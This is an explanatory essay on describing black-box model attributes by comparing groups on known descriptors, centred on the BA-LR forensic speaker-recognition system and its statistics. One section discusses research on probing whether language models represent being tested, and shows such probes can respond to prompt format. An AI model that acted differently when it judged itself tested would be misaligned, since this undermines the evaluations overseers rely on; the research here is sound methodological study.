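# Explaining a black-box attribute by the descriptors that separate two groups

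## The problem and the three-step method

A machine-learning model is a *black box* when people can observe its outputs but cannot see or understand how it produces them. An *attribute* is a value that the black box assigns to an input and whose meaning somebody wants to explain, such as an on/off property of a voice or a risk score for a borrower. One way to explain an attribute is to gather inputs with the attribute and inputs without it, measure both groups on *descriptors*, which are variables that people already understand, and find the descriptors that best separate the groups. For example, if recordings with an unknown voice property are mostly high-pitched and recordings without it are mostly low-pitched, the investigator includes pitch in the description of that property.

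The method requires only inputs, outputs and a way of measuring the inputs, so it suits almost any model. It is harder to say what the resulting description proves about the model. A speaker-recognition system built in Avignon is a good case to study because its attributes are used directly to calculate a number meant for a court.

### A voice system with 205 unnamed attributes

Speaker recognition is the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Most current systems use a deep neural network to turn each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, then compare the two lists with a simple formula. Forensic voice experts report the result as a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one person made both recordings divided by its probability if two people did. They follow DNA analysts in this, as Wang and Hughes (2024) recount in *Balancing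 validity and reliability as a function of sampling variability*. If the ratio is 50, the court should multiply its prior odds that the speaker is the same by 50. Ben-Amor (2024), in *Deep modeling based on voice attributes for explainable speaker recognition*, explains that a practitioner who reports only this number cannot say which features of the voice produced it, or whether those features are reliable.

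Imen Ben-Amor and her supervisor Jean-François Bonastre designed BA-LR, short for binary-attribute-based likelihood ratio, to make that number explainable. They took a standard speaker network with 256 outputs and changed its last layer so that many outputs fall to zero. They then trained it to identify the speaker, using about a million recordings of 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a mostly English collection. According to LIAvignon's *BA-LR*, the project's code page, they replace every non-zero output with 1 after training. They discard the outputs that are never active, which leaves 205. Each recording becomes a list of 205 attributes, each present or absent.

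Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues point out in *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes* that the training used only speaker labels. An attribute could therefore have captured any property that helps to separate speakers. The training did not name these properties, and the attributes are identified by numbers such as BA9 and BA51. Two years after that first attempt to describe the attributes, Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025) still called their nature "not completely understood" in *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*.

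The yes/no format reduces accuracy. The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs as often as it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs. On VoxCeleb1, a test collection that shares no speakers with the training data, Ben-Amor and colleagues measured 3.7% for BA-LR and 1.37% for the ordinary system. The gap was smaller on VOiCES, a collection recorded in difficult conditions, where BA-LR scored 4.7% and the ordinary system 3.96%. Ben-Amor reports that a later version, which derives 512 attributes from an ordinary system's output, lowered the VoxCeleb1 figure to 2.46%.

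### How one attribute moves the verdict

BA-LR computes a separate likelihood ratio for each attribute and multiplies them together. *La voix, une modalité d'identification unique avec ses limites et ses risques* (Bonastre, 2024) gives a schematic example with four attributes, whose ratios of 5, 10, 2 and 0.5 multiply to 50. The ratio of 0.5 counts against a common speaker. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the attributes are independent; where they overlap, the product counts the same evidence twice.

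Three quantities, estimated from the training speakers, determine each ratio:

- *Typicality* is a measure of how common the attribute is. It is the share of speaker pairs in which both speakers have shown the attribute in at least one recording.
- *Drop-out* is the probability that the attribute is missing from a recording by a speaker who has shown it elsewhere.
- *Drop-in* is the probability of a false detection, caused by noise for instance. The designers set it to a fixed factor times the typicality.

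An attribute that neither recording shows barely affects the total, Ben-Amor found. One that only a single recording shows pulls the total down, and one that both show pushes it up. For this last case Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed, in *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, derive a formula. With T for typicality, O for drop-out and D for the fixed drop-in factor, it comes to

LR = (1 + (D·T)²) / (T · (1 − O + D·T)²)

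The numerator represents the prosecution's account, in which there is one speaker. Either that speaker has the attribute, and the formula treats its detection in both recordings as certain, or both detections are false. The denominator represents the defence's account, in which two different people happen to match. Each recording then shows the attribute either because no drop-out occurred (1 − O) or because of a false detection (D·T).

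In Bonastre's slides, BA9 has a typicality of 0.156 and a drop-out of 0.458. With the drop-in factor of 0.26 tuned on VoxCeleb2 in the forensic study, a match on BA9 multiplies the odds that the speaker is the same by about 19. BA207 is far more common, with a typicality of 0.565, and far less reliable, with a drop-out of 0.783; its ratio is about 14. If BA207 had BA9's drop-out, its ratio would be only about 4. Rarity therefore raises the weight of a match, as it should, but so does unreliability, because drop-out appears only in the denominator, even though a speaker whose attribute often goes missing is also less likely to match himself. Reliability was meant to raise the weight. Ben-Amor pictures an expert who can tell the court that nasality has the biggest weight because it is rare and reliable. A later toolkit, described in Inria's manual *Scorers*, uses a different formula by default,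 which Inria fits to how often each speaker shows the attribute.

The forensic study also tested BA-LR on recordings of 302 Dutch men. The equal error rate was between 0.4% and 1.3% with a headset microphone, but between 10% and 13% on intercepted telephone calls, roughly one to two points worse than the ordinary system. Recording conditions evidently affect the attributes a good deal, which matters when interpreting what they mean.

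A court that receives a BA-LR result can therefore see that BA9 multiplied the odds by 19 and can dispute the typicality or drop-out used to calculate that figure, but it still does not know what BA9 is.

### Three steps from an attribute to a description

Earlier work on voice networks mostly relied on recordings labelled by hand for accent, style or dialect. Ben-Amor and colleagues wanted a procedure that needed no new labels, could handle a very large collection and produced results that a speech expert could interpret. Their 2023 method treats each attribute separately.

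1. Form two groups. The *positive group* contains recordings in which the attribute is present. The *negative group* contains recordings chosen for comparison, in which it is absent; here they come from speakers who never show it.
2. Measure the descriptors. Software computes the same acoustic variables for every recording in both groups, among them pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract, without using the black box.
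3. Select and weight. A statistical procedure or a small readable model picks out the descriptors that best separate the groups and gives each a share of the credit.

The method produces a *mapping*, a stated relation between the descriptors and the attribute, usually given as a weighted list. The readable model in the last step is a *surrogate model*, trained to reproduce the black box's output from the descriptors alone. In the Avignon work, it is a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions such as whether the average pitch is above some value. Because a surrogate can memorise its training examples, investigators test it on *held-out data*, inputs not used in training. Its *fidelity* is how closely its output matches the black box's on those inputs.

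Ben-Amor and colleagues base the whole procedure on the explicit assumption that phonetic variables "are likely to be good descriptors of the attribute" if they effectively separate recordings with the attribute from recordings without it.

### What the result could mean

If the method ranks pitch first for some attribute, readers could interpret this in three ways.

- *Covariation*: in this sample, pitch varies with the attribute.
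- *Information*: the attribute carries information about pitch. Anyone who knows whether the attribute is present can guess the pitch of a new recording better than someone who does not.
- *Dependence*: the model's output depends on pitch. If an experimenter changes the pitch of a recording, leaves the rest as it was and runs the model again, the attribute changes in at least some cases.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose there are 200 recordings, half by women and half by men, and every woman speaks at 200 hertz and every man at 120. Eighty of the women and twenty of the men used a headset, and the others used a telephone. The network's attribute responds only to a faint hiss, which only the headset produces.

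The positive group then has 80 women and 20 men, with an average pitch of 184 hertz. The negative group has the reverse mix and an average of 136 hertz. Pitch separates the groups well, so covariation holds. A surrogate with the single rule "present if the pitch is above 160 hertz" agrees with the black box on 160 of the 200 recordings, and it would do about as well on held-out recordings from the same collection. Information also holds for recordings gathered in the same way, because learning that the attribute is present raises the probability of a 200-hertz voice from 50% to 80%. Dependence fails completely. If we raise the pitch of a man's telephone recording to 200 hertz, the attribute stays absent because there is still no hiss.

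Microphone type is a *confounder*, a variable linked to both the attribute and a descriptor that can make them vary together even though neither affects the other. Testing on held-out data does not rule out this effect, because the women in the held-out part used headsets just as often.

BA-LR has confounders of this kind. Millot, Gendrot and Bonastre (2024), in *Identification du locuteur*, compared how often each attribute was active in French speakers with creaky, breathy and ordinary voices. Women made up 58% of the breathy group and 16% of the creaky one, so an attribute linked to the speaker's sex could be mistaken for one linked to breathiness. Of the eight attributes that differed most between the groups, three were significantly linked to sex and pitch. When the researchers listened to the recordings, they also found that BA51, which had looked like a marker of breathy voice, was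 active when there was breath from the speaker or echo from the room and equipment, notably when people spoke close to the microphone.

The claim that an attribute contains information about a trait is easily confused with the claim that the extractor depends on that trait. Millot and colleagues trained decision trees in the opposite direction, to guess a speaker's traits from the attributes, and identified the speaker's gender correctly in 86% of test recordings, against 50% for a random guess. (Most of their speakers were men, so always answering "male" might also have beaten 50%.) They assume that an attribute that helps with such a task encodes at least part of the trait, which is the information claim. In their discussion they go further and write that the extractor "does rely in part on [the traits] in its decision-making process". This is a claim of dependence, which guessing gender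 from the attributes cannot establish. To establish it, they would have had to alter the voices and run the extractor again.

The difference matters in court. An expert who says that a match on nasality made it 19 times as likely that the two recordings share a speaker leads the court to believe that the figure is based on nasality. If the attribute actually responds to the microphone, and both recordings were made with the same kind of microphone, the figure is weak evidence of who was speaking.

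### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Whether covariation is enough without dependence depends on what somebody wants to know. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that many disputes over explanation methods arise because people don't state what they want to know. They distinguish two purposes. An auditor examines the model sceptically, to find faults or to check it against legal and ethical standards. A scientist uses the model to learn about what it represents, and has to trust it to some degree.

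In the running example, a researcher wants to know how pupils' skill in language relates to their skill in mathematics. She trains a neural network to predict mathematics grades from all the information in a Portuguese school data set, including grades in Portuguese, age and parents' education. For each grade in Portuguese, she then averages the network's predictions over the pupils who have that grade. If the network is accurate, the resulting curve is a fair estimate of the mathematics grade to expect from pupils with a given grade in Portuguese.

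If the network ignored the Portuguese grade and relied on the other variables, the curve could still rise, because pupils with good Portuguese grades also differ from the rest in those variables. The curve would still be useful to the researcher, who wants to know how the two grades go together in the world. But an auditor would be wrong to take it as proof that the network uses the Portuguese grade. To test that, he would need to change that grade alone and watch the prediction, even if this produced combinations that no real pupil has. The researcher, too, would need further assumptions to conclude that better Portuguese causes better mathematics, since the curve shows only an association.

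BA-LR has both kinds of user. A defence lawyer or forensic institute auditing the system needs to know what the attribute depends on. A phonetician may be content with covariation, provided it also appears in other collections of recordings. Ben-Amor recommends the method to phoneticians for discovering new combinations of descriptors, and a combination that reliably distinguishes a group of speakers is worth studying whether or not the network computes it. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the scientist has to audit the model first, because a model with unknown faults is unreliable to learn from.

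They developed their account for models that predict a *true outcome*, a fact that people can check the prediction against. The researcher has the pupils' actual mathematics grades, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay. BA9 has no such outcome. Nobody has a list of the voices that really have BA9, so a phonetician who doubts its description can check it only with the model, new recordings and other listeners.

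## Forming the two groups and choosing the descriptors

The description of an attribute such as BA9 depends on which recordings the investigators compare and what they measure in them. Either choice can lead to a description that fits the recordings well but is wrong.

### How BA-LR sorts the recordings

Ben-Amor and colleagues draw both groups from VoxCeleb2, the collection used to train the network. They randomly delete negatives, the extracts by speakers who never show the attribute, until the two groups are the same size. If they kept nine negatives for every positive, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy by always answering "absent".

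Requiring that speakers in the negative group never show the attribute is a strict condition. Under Ben-Amor's rule, a single extract with the attribute is enough to put it in a speaker's profile, and *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) reports an average of 185 extracts per speaker. If noise caused the attribute to be detected falsely in 1% of extracts, a speaker who lacks it and has 185 extracts would have an 84% chance of being excluded from the negative group. For a speaker with 50 extracts, the chance would be about 40%. The negative group would therefore over-represent speakers with few recordings or unusually clean ones.

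The rule also excludes many extracts. BA207's typicality of 0.565 is a share of speaker pairs, so about three quarters of speakers (√0.565 ≈ 0.75) have the attribute in at least one extract. Its drop-out is 0.783, which means that these speakers lack it in 78% of their extracts on average. Those extracts cannot enter either group, because the attribute is absent from them but present in other extracts from the same speaker. They are also the recordings that could show what changes in a person's voice when the attribute disappears.

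The comparison is then between two sets of people, and any difference between those sets can separate the groups. The speakers in VoxCeleb2, which Chung and colleagues collected from YouTube, differ in many ways. 61% are men, they have 145 nationalities, and their videos range from studio interviews to stadium speeches and clips from hand-held cameras. Deleting negatives at random makes the groups equal in size but leaves their mix of sexes, accents and microphones unchanged.

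### Speakers as the units

A man with a low voice has a low voice in nearly all of his recordings, so a million extracts provide fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence. Lazic (2010) discusses the error of treating repeated observations of one subject as independent in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

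If two recordings of the same speaker have a correlation of r on some descriptor, then m recordings are worth m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.5 and m at 185, the result is about 2. On that assumption, all of VoxCeleb2's training extracts would give about as much information about pitch as 12,000 recordings by 12,000 different people. If a statistical test treats every extract as independent, even tiny differences between the groups will be highly significant.

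The same reasoning applies when researchers hold back data to test a surrogate. If extracts from one speaker fall on both sides of the split, the surrogate can do well by memorising that speaker's voice. Ben-Amor and colleagues avoided this by testing on VoxCeleb1, which has different speakers, and Millot and colleagues (2025) avoided it by keeping all of a speaker's extracts in either the training set or the test set.

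### Why pitch can separate groups that differ in breath

Suppose an attribute responds only to breathiness, the sound of air escaping between the vocal folds. In a sample of 200 women and 200 men, 100 of the women and 20 of the men have breathy voices. The women have an average pitch of 200 hertz and the men 120, whether or not their voices are breathy.

| Group | Women | Men | Average pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
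| Attribute present | 100 | 20 | 186.7 Hz |
| Attribute absent, everyone | 100 | 180 | 148.6 Hz |
| Attribute absent, thinned at random to 120 | about 43 | about 77 | about 148.6 Hz |
| Attribute absent, matched on sex | 100 | 20 | 186.7 Hz |

The two groups differ in pitch by 38 hertz, although the attribute does not depend on pitch. Random thinning does not remove this gap, but *matching* does. Matching means choosing negatives that resemble the positives on some other variable. Here that variable is sex, and the gap falls to zero when the investigator picks 100 women and 20 men who lack the attribute.

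The example begins with equal numbers of women and men, so a balanced collection can still produce unbalanced groups. Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026), in *VoxAnon*, selected 1,000 VoxCeleb2 speakers, half of them women, with equal or similar numbers in four age bands, four accents and three pitch ranges. If breathiness is more common among the women in that set, the positive group will still be mostly female. An investigator could draw matched groups from the set, because each speaker is labelled and there are plenty of speakers of each kind. But Dufour and colleagues balanced the variables one at a time, so some combinations of sex, age and accent may be scarce.

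The labels vary in quality. *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition* (Hechmi, Trong and colleagues, 2021) took speakers' ages from celebrity databases. Dufour and colleagues had no such record to check against for 554 of their 1,000 speakers, and kept an age band estimated by software. The software's developers reported 74% accuracy for age. Matching the two groups on a label that is wrong about a quarter of the time will leave part of any age difference in place.

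Epidemiologists have long used a similar design, the case-control study. They start with people who have a disease and people who don't, then look back for differences in what they were exposed to. Here the attribute takes the place of the disease, and the descriptor takes the place of the exposure. When the two groups are matched on a variable, *Causal Diagrams*, a methods paper, recommends also adjusting for that variable in the analysis. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, ignoring the matching usually pushes the result towards "no difference", and for variables such as age and sex, comparing people within each category is enough.

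A modified version of the example shows why. Breathy speakers of each sex now have a pitch 10 hertz higher than other speakers of that sex, the standard deviation within each sex is 15 hertz, and women make up half of each matched group. Among women alone, the gap is two thirds of a standard deviation, which is easy to detect. Pooling the sexes raises the standard deviation to about 43 hertz, because it now includes the 80 hertz difference between them, and the same gap is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. A classifier trained on the pooled groups could easily miss it.

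Once investigators have matched on a variable, they can no longer assess that variable, as *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* points out. If an attribute responds to the speaker's sex, comparing groups matched on sex will not show it. Matching on sex also removes much of the variation in pitch, since the two are physiologically linked. If every woman has the attribute and no man does, matching on sex is impossible, and no sorting of the recordings can show whether the attribute responds to sex, pitch or something else that differs between women and men. Finally, investigators can match only on recorded variables, and none of the VoxCeleb labels mentioned here identifies the microphone.

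### Creaky and breathy voices in French

Millot and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem as in the invented example, but with real speakers, whom they grouped by a descriptor instead of an attribute. The descriptor was *phonation type*, the way the vocal folds vibrate. The folds vibrate irregularly in creaky voice and let air through in breathy voice. Phoneticians call ordinary voice *modal*.

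Carole Millot labelled speakers from PTSVOX, a French collection, by ear. She found 38 creaky, 31 breathy and 32 modal speakers, and added a control group of 100 chosen at random, for a total of 201 speakers and 20,832 three-second extracts. She counted speakers as creaky or breathy only if they used that kind of voice in about two thirds of the material. A second listener relabelled a tenth of the extracts and agreed well with her (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

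For each attribute, the researchers divided the activation rate in each group by the rate in the control group. BA5, for instance, was active 1.53 times as often in creaky speakers as in the controls, and 0.42 times as often in breathy speakers. They kept the eight attributes with the widest gap between creaky and breathy speakers. Because the groups had an unequal mix of sexes, this selection favoured attributes linked to sex as well as those linked to phonation.

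The researchers accounted for sex in the analysis, with *mixed-effects models*, rather than by matching the groups. These regressions estimate the effect of some variables while holding others constant. They also give each speaker a separate baseline, so that hundreds of extracts by one person do not count as hundreds of independent cases. The researchers tested each attribute against sex, pitch and two measures of phonation. These measures were h1−h2, the difference in strength between the two lowest harmonics of the voice, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR), which falls as the signal gets noisier. They accepted a link only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if no link existed, was below 0.005.

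| Attribute | Significant link | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| BA141 | sex, pitch | women with high voices |
| BA144 | sex, pitch | men with low voices |
| BA157 | sex, pitch | women with low voices |
| BA5 | h1−h2, HNR | at least 0.7 seconds of creaky voice |
| BA85 | h1−h2, HNR | mostly long creaky vowels, such as a drawn-out "euh" |
| BA51 | h1−h2, HNR | breath, or echo in the recording |
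| BA27 | HNR | speakers who sound short of breath |
| BA3 | none | unexplained; perhaps age, accent or a voice disorder |

Without the models, a reader could have taken BA141 for a marker of breathiness. Some of the other results are less certain. The paper gives the same p-value, 0.0000631, for all six links to sex and pitch. Six separate tests are unlikely to agree to three digits, so the exact figure is doubtful. The researchers also chose the eight attributes using the same recordings they tested them on, which makes significant links to phonation easier to find. BA85 was more active in all three labelled groups than in the control group, and three times as active in modal speakers as in the controls. A random mixture of creaky, breathy and modal voices should not fall below all three groups, so the control recordings probably differed from the others in something besides phonation. BA27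 was also more active the more typically feminine a woman's voice sounded to two of the researchers, so "short of breath" is only one possible description of it.

BA51's link to HNR had the smallest p-value in the study, but BA51 was also active for echo. The researchers' models could control for sex because the data included each speaker's sex. They could not control for echo, which was unlabelled and which the researchers found only by listening.

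### Comparing a speaker with himself

An investigator can also hold sex and accent constant by comparing extracts in which a speaker shows the attribute with extracts in which the same speaker does not. BA-LR has plenty of material for this, since the average speaker with BA9 lacks it in 46% of extracts. VoxCeleb2 has about seven extracts per video, so the investigator could even compare extracts from a single video, which would keep the microphone and the room nearly the same.

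A same-speaker comparison can show what makes an attribute come and go in one person, but not why some people have it and others never do. If an attribute reflects the length of the vocal tract, which hardly changes in an adult, the comparison will find only what causes the network to miss it, such as background noise. The method suits creaky voice better than breathy voice, because a speaker's creak alternates with modal voice while breathiness is always present, as Millot and colleagues observed in 2025.

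Both comparisons are worth running, because a descriptor that separates the speakers and also follows the attribute within each speaker is hard to attribute to sex or accent. One that only separates the speakers may still be correct, but it needs matching or some other check.

### Minimal pairs, and a mistake with language models

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in only one property. Language model researchers can make such pairs easily by rewriting text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to look for the internal activity that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Each pair presents the same task, once as a user's request and once as part of a test, with similar style, length and topic.

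*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines what happens when researchers use two large sets of prompts without pairing them in this way. Usually, the test prompts come from *benchmarks*, standard sets of exam questions for language models, and the ordinary prompts come from real users' chats. Researchers then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to tell the two apart. When it succeeds, they conclude that the model represents whether it is being tested. But the sets also differ in format, because benchmark questions follow rigid templates, such as a question with four lettered options, and users write freely.

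The sets also differed in length: the median was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for chats. To remove this difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chats from each band, which gave her 1,076 prompts per group. She trained a probe on these groups, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Then she had another language model rewrite users' requests in benchmark format, without making them tests.

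The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. It classified none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark as tests, although they came from a test set. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The probe was therefore responding to the template. When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted purpose, it classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests.

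The repair may be less complete than that figure suggests. In both formats, all the ordinary prompts came from the same collection of chats and all the test prompts came from published benchmarks, so the second probe could still be responding to the subjects people typically raise in chats. Crossing purpose with format removes the effect of format, but not other differences between the sources.

Devbunova's groups started from a property that researchers had in mind, whereas BA-LR's start from an attribute that nobody understands. For voices, minimal pairs can therefore help to test a description only after the group comparison has suggested one. A phonetician could record an actor reading the same sentence in a breathy and a modal voice, with the same microphone, and check whether BA51 changes. But she cannot make a minimal pair for BA9 until somebody has proposed what BA9 is.

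### Where to draw the line in a continuous attribute

Attributes do not always come labelled as present or absent. LIAvignon's code turns every output above zero into 1, so an extract that barely activates an attribute counts the same in the positive group as one that activates it strongly. Ben-Amor calls this conversion after training "not ideal", and her later version makes the values binary during training.

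An investigator explaining a risk score has to choose the cut-off herself. Comparing only the highest and lowest scores makes the differences clearer, but it can also make a descriptor look more important. Suppose a borrower's debt has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, and both follow a normal distribution. Average debt differs by about 0.5 standard deviations between the upper and lower halves of the scores, and by about 1.05 between the top and bottom tenths. The second comparison makes debt look twice as important, although its relation to the score is the same. It also leaves out the borrowers in the middle, where a bank's decision may be hardest.

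If a decision depends on a particular cut-off, the groups should be split there. A bank that refuses loans above a score of 0.7 needs to know what separates borrowers on either side of 0.7. BA-LR calculates its likelihood ratios from the values 0 and 1, so a description meant for a court should keep the cut-off at zero, even if that split is crude. A researcher interested in the network itself could use the original numbers. In either case, the analysis is worth repeating with a few different cut-offs, since a descriptor that ranks first at only one of them is a weak candidate.

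### What to measure

Ben-Amor and colleagues described every extract with 88 acoustic variables called eGeMAPS, an extended version of the set that Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*, proposed as a shared standard. Researchers had been choosing acoustic measures selectively and calculating them in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Free software called openSMILE calculates the variables. It takes about 25 basic measurements throughout the recording and summarises most of them with averages, percentiles and similar figures. The basic measurements include:

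- *pitch*, on a scale of semitones, where 120 and 200 hertz are about nine semitones apart;
- *formants*, the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between vowels and between speakers;
- *jitter*, the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next;
- *shimmer*, the corresponding variation in strength;
- *loudness* and the harmonics-to-noise ratio.

With a fixed set of descriptors, nobody can pick variables to suit a favourite explanation, the software can process a million recordings without human labelling, and investigators can compare all 205 attributes on the same terms. However, the description can contain only what is in the set. The 88 variables do not include a direct measure of nasality, regional accent or room echo. Ben-Amor imagines an expert telling a court about nasality, but this procedure could not have given the expert that term.

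The method attributes the difference between the groups to the descriptors it has, so it produces a ranked list even when the right descriptor is missing. In the pitch example, an investigator who has no measure of breathiness and does not match the groups on sex will find that pitch explains the attribute fairly well. If she matches on sex, pitch drops out and nothing separates the groups. That result is more useful, because she can see from it that she has not yet measured the right thing. A descriptor can also be too broad. Echo and breath can both lower the harmonics-to-noise ratio, so the ratio cannot show which of them activates BA51. Investigators who know the true outcome can use it as a further test for missing descriptors, but BA-LR's attributes have no true outcome.

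Human labels are the main alternative. They can cover traits that no formula captures, and a judge will understand "creaky voice" more readily than a spectral slope. Ben-Amor lists the lack of a description for people outside phonetics as a weakness of her own results. But labelling takes experts a lot of work. For their 2025 study, Millot and colleagues had three experts judge 225 extracts, and after discussion they had only 12 clear examples of breathy voice. To find more, they searched for recordings with similar acoustic measurements and sent 512 candidates to the experts, who all agreed on 200. The experts also had to decide how much breath makes a voice breathy, so the descriptor needs a cut-off too.

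*CoLMbo-SV* (2026) builds a speaker-recognition system whose evidence consists of named measurements, such as pitch, formants and jitter, so there is no need to search for a description afterwards. The system therefore cannot use properties of the voice that nobody has learned to measure, including any such properties that BA-LR has discovered.

Investigators have to measure every descriptor without using the black box. Suppose they train a breathiness detector on the internal activity of the BA-LR network and use its output as a descriptor. If echo affects that activity, it will affect both BA51 and the detector. The two will agree on echoing recordings of ordinary voices, and the agreement will look like confirmation that BA51 represents breathiness. Human listeners can introduce the same circularity, because someone who knows which extracts activate BA51 and expects breath is more likely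 to hear it. Listeners should therefore label the recordings before they learn the attribute values.

Using separate software does not make the measurements fully independent either, because the acoustic software and the network process the same recording. A noisy telephone line can disturb the jitter measurement and activate an attribute at the same time. Ages from a celebrity database avoid this problem because they do not come from the audio. The problem remains when another neural network estimates age from the voice, since noise that raises its estimate may well affect the first network too.

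## Selecting descriptors with statistical tests

Measuring the two groups produces a table with one row per recording and one column per descriptor (88 in BA-LR). The simplest way to find the descriptors that separate the groups is to test each column on its own.

### One descriptor at a time

Suppose a descriptor has the values 2, 4 and 6 in three recordings with the attribute, and 5, 7 and 9 in three recordings without it. The *difference in means* is 7 − 4 = 3. This difference is in the descriptor's own units, so a difference of 3 hertz in pitch cannot be compared with one of 3 decibels in loudness. Dividing it by the standard deviation within the groups, which is 2 here, gives an *effect size* of 1.5, which can be compared across descriptors. A *t-test* divides the same difference by the error expected from sampling. With three recordings in each group, the p-value is 0.14, so chance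 remains a plausible explanation.

A *rank test* uses only the order of the values, so one badly mismeasured pitch cannot dominate the result. The Mann–Whitney test compares every positive with every negative, and here the negative is higher in 8 of the 9 pairs. Of the 20 ways to divide these six values into two groups of three, 4 are at least this lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is 0.2.

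The same count gives the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of one group above a cut-off against the share of the other as the cut-off moves along the descriptor. Here the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, which is the probability that a randomly chosen negative has a higher value than a randomly chosen positive. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation.

AUC can miss errors in a yes/no descriptor, such as "creaky". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for how well a label describes one unit of a neural network. In their simplest example, a unit responds to dogs and cats. A score that checks only the pictures that activate the unit rates "animal" as highly as "pet", because both labels cover all of those pictures. To find such failures, they corrupted correct labels, either deleting many of them or adding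 false ones, and checked whether each score fell. AUC and the difference in means failed. Five scores passed, including the ordinary correlation coefficient and *intersection over union*, the number of inputs with both the label and the attribute divided by the number with either.

BA-LR's balanced groups make this problem worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recordings have an attribute, and a label applies to those 100 and to 100 others. The label is twice as broad as it should be, and its intersection over union is 0.5. If the investigator keeps only 100 of the 9,900 negatives, about one of them will have the label, and the intersection over union rises to 0.99. Balanced groups are useful for finding descriptors, but the investigator should check a candidate's breadth on the whole collection.

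Tests of means and ranks also miss an attribute that appears at both ends of a scale. If the network detects both very low and very high voices, the two groups can have the same average pitch and an AUC of 0.5. *Mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, can detect this pattern. However, it is hard to estimate for continuous variables, as *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) explains.

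### Combining descriptors: Fisher's discriminant

A descriptor that does not separate the groups at all can still help when combined with another. The classical way to combine descriptors comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, looked for the weighted sum of four flower measurements that best separates species of iris. His criterion was the difference between the species' average sums, divided by the standard deviation of the sum within species. For two groups, the best weights are

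weights = W⁻¹ × (difference in means)

where W is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the overlap between descriptors.

In an invented example, a voice attribute responds only to breathiness. One descriptor measures noise during speech, which is breath plus room noise. Another measures noise in the pauses, which is room noise alone. Breath averages 2 units higher in the positive group, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Room noise has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 2.

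Noise during speech then has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so its effect size is 2/√5, or about 0.9, and the best cut-off classifies 67% of recordings correctly. Noise in the pauses has an effect size of zero, so any test that considers descriptors one at a time would discard it. Fisher's formula gives the two descriptors equal and opposite weights. Subtracting the noise in the pauses from the noise during speech removes the room noise and leaves breath, which has an effect size of 2 and classifies 84% of recordings correctly.

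The example also shows that the weights are easy to misread. Noise in the pauses has as large a weight as noise during speech, but only because it corrects the measurement of noise during speech. The attribute does not respond to room noise. An expert who told a court that the attribute "reflects breath and background noise" would be wrong about the background noise.

Fisher's data on 50 flowers from each of three species show how much extra measurements can add. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, reports that Fisher's rule assigns 117 of the 150 flowers to the right species using only sepal length and width. Adding the two petal measurements lets a single weighted sum assign 148 correctly. Mardia also notes that two of the species came from the same natural colony and the third from another, so the third may differ from the others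 partly because it grew in a different place. Similarly, two groups of voices may differ partly because they were recorded with different microphones.

A weighted sum cannot capture every combination of descriptors. Suppose an attribute is present in women with low voices and men with high voices. If the groups with and without the attribute have the same average pitch and are each half female, no weighted sum of sex and pitch separates them, although the two variables together determine the attribute. Guyon and Elisseeff give an abstract version of this case, in which two variables that are useless alone separate the groups well together, but not with a straight line.

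### Stepwise selection and Wilks' lambda

Fisher's formula gives a weight to every descriptor, and a list of 88 weights is too long to be a useful description. Ben-Amor and colleagues therefore use *stepwise discriminant analysis* to select a shorter list. They start with an empty list, and at each step they add the descriptor that gives the greatest separation together with those already chosen. They stop when the p-value reaches 0.01. They also select descriptors with the decision trees described in the next section, and the two methods agree on about 80% of descriptors.

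They measure separation with *Wilks' lambda*:

λ = det(A) / det(A + B)

A is the variation within the groups, and B is the variation between them. With a single descriptor, each is a number, and λ is the share of the total variation that lies within the groups. With several descriptors, A and B are matrices, and the determinant, det, measures the overall spread while accounting for correlations between descriptors. A λ of 1 means the groups have identical averages, and a λ near 0 means they are almost completely separate.

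The six values from the beginning of this section make it possible to work out λ by hand.

1. The positives 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4. Their squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8.
2. The negatives 5, 7 and 9 have a mean of 7, and their squared distances also add up to 8. So A = 16.
3. All six values have a mean of 5.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 29.5. This is A + B, so B = 13.5.
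4. λ = 16/29.5, or about 0.54. Slightly over half of the variation lies within the groups.

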